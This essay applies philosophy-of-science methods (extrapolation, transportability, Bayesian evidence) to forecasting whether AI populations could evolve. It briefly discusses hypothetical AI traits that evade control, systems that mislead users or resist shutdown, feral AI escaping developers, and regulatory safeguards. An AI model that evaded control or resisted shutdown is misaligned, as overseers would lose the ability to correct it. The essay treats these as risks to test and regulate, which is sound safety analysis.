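If forecasters wait to see whether AI follows a pattern from the history of life, their forecast will come too late to be useful. They can instead draw inferences from populations that people have studied to one that they haven't. Medical researchers face the same problem when they use animals to learn about people, and philosophers of science have studied it for decades.

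### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a substance gives rats cancer, and researchers want to know whether it does the same to people. *Causal Disanalogy I* (LaFollette and Shanks, 1996) sets out three requirements for this inference. Rats and people must share certain properties, those properties must be causally connected with the cancer, and there must be no other difference between the species that would change the result. The last requirement is hard to establish because nobody can be confident of it before testing people. A shared function doesn't establish it. For example, bats and butterflies both fly, but their wings evolved separately.

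The philosopher Daniel Steel called the resulting difficulty the *extrapolator's circle* in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). For example, researchers study rats because they can learn only a limited amount from studying humans directly. But to show that rats are a good model for humans, they seem to need detailed knowledge of humans, and once they have it they no longer need the rats. Similarly, someone who knew enough about AI development to prove that it would repeat an evolutionary pattern could probably forecast that development without referring to evolution.

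In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott argues against solving this problem by assuming that the model and the target are alike until someone finds a difference. People know of few differences between things they have hardly studied, so this rule would make extrapolation easiest to justify where they know least.

### Comparing only the doubtful stages

Steel's answer was to trace a process step by step in the model, then compare the model with the target only at the steps where important differences are likely. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison made by mould. It causes cancer in rats, but researchers had not found this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too.

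Species often differ in how they break down poisons, so researchers compared that stage in mice, rats and humans. According to Trott, the first phase was similar in all three. In the next phase, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not, so the rat was the better guide to humans. The researchers could use human cells in a dish for part of the comparison, and they never had to follow the whole process in a living person.

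Confirming a late step can also make it unnecessary to check several earlier ones. If aflatoxin can cause cancer only by damaging cells in a certain way, and it does that damage in human cells, then no earlier difference between rats and people has prevented the damage.

The Price equation suggests where to look for such a step in AI. Selection on a trait has to appear as a covariance between having the trait and leaving more copies, whether the cause is customers' taste, competition between companies or the behaviour of the systems themselves. Inheritance is the other stage to compare, because AI and organisms plainly differ there. A researcher could begin by measuring whether models with the trait leave more copies and whether those copies keep it.

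*Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) uses mosquito nets to illustrate a limit of this method. Steel's researchers were explaining something that had already happened, since people had been exposed to aflatoxin and some had cancer. But suppose that free nets have reduced malaria in one region, and a government wants to know whether they would do so in another, where people might use them for fishing. If nobody there has ever received a net, existing statistics can't show how people would use one. The government could find out by handing out nets, but then it would no longer need the study from the first region.

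Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process instead. Researchers could expose local mosquitoes to the insecticide and ask residents what they would do with a net, although people may misjudge or misreport their own behaviour. Most forecasts about evolving AI are closer to the mosquito net case than to the aflatoxin case, because they concern conditions that have not yet occurred. Researchers can test some steps in sealed simulations, but they have no equivalent of the residents to interview.

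### Transportability

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, treat the problem mathematically. A causal effect is *transportable* if researchers can work it out for a new population by combining experiments done elsewhere with observations of the new population. Suppose that a trial in Los Angeles measures how well a treatment works at each age, and that New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the effect in New York is

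$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ age. The star marks New York, and $do(x)$ means that researchers imposed the treatment rather than just observing who took it. The formula averages the Los Angeles results for each age, weighted by the share of New Yorkers who are that age.

An invented example shows how this might work for AI. Suppose that experimenters introduce a trait into many small populations of AI agents. It spreads in 5% of the populations whose reproduction people control and in 80% of those whose reproduction they don't. If nine in ten populations outside the laboratory are uncontrolled, the expected rate there is

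$$0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 72.5\%$$

If only one in twenty is uncontrolled, the expected rate is 8.75%. The same experiments would support an alarming forecast or a fairly reassuring one, depending on the uncontrolled share, which laboratory experiments cannot determine. Much of the dispute between Hendrycks and his critics is about that share.

The calculation also needs the right measure of control. In another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, researchers don't know people's ages, so they record their language skills instead. People with the same skills may be of different ages in the two cities, and so respond differently to the treatment. Forecasters could be misled in the same way if they took an open licence as a sign that nobody controlled a model's reproduction. Suppose nine in ten openly licensed populations were uncontrolled in the laboratory, but only two in ten were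 uncontrolled outside it. The trait would then spread in 72.5% of openly licensed populations in the laboratory and in 20% of those outside.

A trait could change how well people control an AI system, whereas a treatment doesn't change a patient's age. If it does, the forecaster needs to know the share of populations that are uncontrolled after the trait has appeared. If the trait helped systems evade control and raised that share from one in twenty to one in two, the expected rate would rise from 8.75% to 42.5%.

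To keep track of such assumptions, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of causes and effects and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Anyone who leaves a mechanism unmarked is assuming that it is the same in both, and should be prepared to defend that assumption. If every mechanism is marked, the experiments provide no information about the new population. Yudkowsky's objection to extending Moore's law amounts to marking the speed at which engineers think as something that might differ.

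The same reasoning applies to comparisons between AI models. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss findings about the inner workings of language models that fail under new conditions, and warn that a correlation can't by itself support a claim about what would happen if someone intervened. The family trees on Hugging Face provide only correlations. If models with permissive licences had more descendants, the licence might be the cause, or developers might give such licences to the models they expect to be popular. A better test would be to release otherwise identical models under randomly chosen licences and count their descendants.

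Broad patterns may also carry over better than detailed ones. *Measurable Does Not Imply Transportable* (2026) examined explanations of grain yields from crop trials and scored how well they matched the following year's results, with 1 as a perfect match. Across five years, explanations based on the general effects of the environment had a median score of 0.83, while explanations of how particular varieties responded to particular environments had a median of only 0.30. Although the substrate stayed the same, the detailed explanations scored 0.82 in 2019 and 0.006 in 2020, so anyone who had checked only 2019 would have trusted them far too much.

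### When a resemblance is weak evidence

Finding a pattern in AI that also occurs in living things should make people more confident that it carries over. How much more depends on how likely the resemblance would have been anyway. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing a match are

$$\text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{match if the pattern transfers})}{P(\text{match if it does not})}$$

Suppose we start out 50% confident that a pattern from evolution transfers to AI, and the probability of seeing a matching pattern in AI is 0.9 if it does and 0.7 if it doesn't. Seeing the match raises our confidence to only 56%. If the second probability is 0.1 instead, our confidence rises to 90%. The S-shaped growth in the number of AI architectures is closer to the first case, because many things unrelated to natural selection also grow quickly and then level off.

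It would take nine independent matches of the weak kind to raise belief from 50% to above 90%. Nine charts drawn from the same collection of papers would not be enough, since they could all share the same errors. A failure to find the pattern is more informative than a match, because it lowers belief from 50% to 25%, while a match raises it by only six points. Researchers who publish only the resemblances are therefore leaving out the stronger evidence.

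Forecasters can estimate the figure of 0.7, rather than guess it, by looking for the pattern in a control group of things that didn't evolve.

### Tests and controls

Each kind of evolutionary pattern needs its own test.

| Kind of pattern | Test | Control group | Result against transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of stated conditions, such as the spread of a variant with a 10% advantage | Breed AI agents in a sealed simulation after measuring the advantage and how well they inherit it | The same agents, copied at random | The variant takes over no more often than in the control group |
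| Statistical regularity, such as the share of changes that do harm | Publish a forecast, then measure AI families that nobody has yet examined | Engineered products that do not copy themselves | The new families miss the forecast, or the controls fit it just as well |
| Prediction about which traits selection favours, such as selfishness | Assign identical populations at random to controlled or uncontrolled reproduction | Populations with the same tasks and training, copied at random | The trait becomes no more common in uncontrolled populations than in the control group |
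| Sequence of historical events, such as the major transitions | Track partners that are becoming more dependent, and check whether each can still reproduce alone | Partners that depend on each other but reproduce separately, such as farmers and wheat | Dependence keeps growing, but the partners never come to reproduce as one |

A single run of the breeding experiment would prove little. Suppose that 10 agents in a population of 1,000 carry the variant, and that each new agent copies a randomly chosen parent, with carriers 10% more likely to be chosen. The variant takes over in about 86% of runs and dies out by chance in the rest. When copying is entirely random, it takes over in 1% of runs. A few dozen runs would easily distinguish selection from chance. If the variant still failed to spread, the most likely reason would be that some condition did not hold, for example because retraining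 weakened the trait. The arithmetic is hardly in doubt, so researchers would learn more by measuring those conditions in real lines of models.

Two results would count against projecting a statistical regularity from evolution onto AI. If forecasts based on the pattern are wrong for new AI families, the pattern isn't reliable even within AI. If jet engines and bridges fit the pattern as well as AI does, it may still help forecast AI, but evolution isn't the reason it holds.

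The choice of products matters too. A jet engine doesn't copy itself, but engineers have copied and improved its design for generations. Researchers could therefore use jet engines to test whether a pattern requires self-copying, but not whether it requires descent. To test descent, they would need products without ancestors, such as programs that separate teams wrote from scratch to the same specification. Even those programmers would have learned from earlier software, so the control would be imperfect.

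Improvement over time is not enough to show that a population is evolving. Gabora and Steel proposed in 2021 that a group could keep adapting through a process like learning, without births, deaths or selection. *Tautology explains evolution without variation and selection* replies that their mathematical model depends on unrealistic assumptions. But a single AI system can improve through training without reproducing, so testing for selection requires counting descendants.

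The crop study is a good example of how to publish a forecast in advance. Before the evaluation, its researchers fixed a 2024 forecast of 0.831 for the broad explanations' score, with an 80% chance that it would fall between 0.755 and 0.942. The actual score was 0.811. They made no such numerical forecast for the detailed explanations, which scored 0.271. Spiro's prediction about the shape of his AI data could be tested the same way if someone also measured a control group.

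Tests of selfishness need a narrower definition than Hendrycks's, which would count any popular product as selfish. Researchers could measure how often systems mislead users or resist being switched off. They should compare systems of equal ability, since a more capable system might show these behaviors more often for reasons unrelated to selection. If the behaviors spread just as readily when people controlled reproduction, that would count against Boudry and Friederich's argument. But any test, including a simulation, could miss rare faults.

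*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes a usable criterion for major transitions from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry. After a transition, things that could previously reproduce independently can reproduce only as parts of something larger. This criterion would miss the arrival of language, so a forecaster has to say in advance which sort of change they expect.

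The criterion can show that a transition has taken place, but not that it was to be expected. To show that, researchers would need to watch many separate histories and count how often each step followed the one before. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* explains why evolving robots can't provide these histories for the earliest transitions. Engineers design the thing that copies itself, so they can't use the robots to study how genes first joined into chromosomes or how DNA took over from RNA. The origin of sex may be easier to study, since robots in one experiment already carry paired sets of genes, breed and die.

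### Measuring whether an AI system can evolve

Before applying any of these results outside the laboratory, people would need to know which real AI systems resemble the uncontrolled populations. Rana and Singh, in their letter to PNAS of July 2026, propose that regulators assess five properties:

- whether the system can copy itself or start new instances without a person
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other components persist and pass to later versions
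- whether the system can produce variants, for example by rewriting, retraining or merging components
- whether anything favours some variants over others, such as test scores, users' attention, sales or success at evading controls
- whether it can act on its surroundings through web browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures

Inheritance, variation and selection on this list correspond to Lewontin's conditions. The ability to copy without help and access to outside resources indicate whether evolution could continue once people stopped taking part. Rana and Singh want regulators to examine all the software around a model, because that software may change even if the weights don't. They cite Continual Harness, a method in which an agent revises its own prompt, skills and memory during one long run.

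They would also require the developers of high-impact agents to keep *lineage records* of system prompts, memories, tool libraries, merged models, adapters (add-on weights), the models that supply rewards during training, and the settings used for each release. These records would fill some of the gaps in the family trees on Hugging Face, and researchers could use them to count descendants and check whether a trait survived copying, the two measurements that the Price equation requires. The records would be least complete for the feral populations that cause the most worry, because they would not cover systems that had escaped their developers.

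The letter proposes measurable thresholds, but most of those it lists are rules. For example, agents should not acquire cloud computing or deploy themselves without supervision, and developers should be able to revoke any variant and should test in advance that they can shut it down. Regulators could add a number from epidemiology, the average number of further copies that each unauthorised copy makes before someone deletes it. If the average is 1.2, a hundred copies become about 620 after ten rounds of copying. If it is 0.8, only about 11 remain. A shrinking population can still produce a dangerous variant, but it has much less time to do so.

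### A second origin of life

Discovering life that began separately from ours would provide evidence that further study of Earth's species cannot. If traits in Earth's lineages are correlated at 0.5, even a million lineages provide no more information than two independent observations. An equally large sample from a separate origin, with the same correlation among its members, would raise that limit to four.

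Finding life with a different genetic molecule would also help biologists choose between the rival descriptions that Goodman's argument makes possible. If its lineages had parasites, "all evolving lineages built from DNA or RNA have parasites" would seem too narrow. If they had none after billions of years, that would be strong evidence against the broader claim that all evolving lineages have parasites. Biologists would first have to rule out a shared ancestor with life on Earth, since meteorites might have carried microbes between Earth and a neighbouring planet.

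We could only have evolved on a planet where life began, and this selection effect weakens Earth's history as evidence of how easily life starts. Finding life that began separately elsewhere would be better evidence, because our existence doesn't depend on it. If that life had never developed beyond simple cells, this would be slight evidence that the later transitions are rare.

Microbes from another planet would presumably have evolved without designers. They could show that a pattern doesn't depend on DNA, but not that it holds when engineers choose the variants and decide which to keep. Self-copying programs that arise from random code have a similar drawback, because people wrote the language they run in. Experiments with AI itself would be more useful than alien microbes for studying the effects of foresight.

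### Claims that have to wait

Some predictions concern things that don't exist yet. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* asks how anyone could assess guesses about a larger organism made up of people if it has not formed or is only beginning to. The same question applies to Wright's global brain and to the idea that people and AI will evolve as one. Hanson's next growth mode can't be confirmed before the economy speeds up, and nobody can safely test whether feral AI would displace humanity.

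Waiting to see whether these claims come true would settle them too late to be useful, which is why Müller and colleagues want precautions now. They add that AI development could accelerate through feedback, so nobody should be very confident about the timing. A forecast without a date is especially hard to refute, because its supporters can always say the event is still to come.

Testing each step separately can still limit how much confidence such a claim deserves. Suppose that AI could displace people through evolution only if systems copied themselves without permission, the copies inherited their differences, selection favoured traits that harm people, and people failed to stop the spread. The whole sequence can't be more probable than its least probable step, so if good evidence put any step at 2%, the forecast could not exceed 2%, however closely the other steps resembled the history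 of life. Confirming the forecast is harder. Even if each step had a 90% chance given the ones before it, the total would be about 66%, and researchers can't test the last step at full scale without risking the disaster itself.
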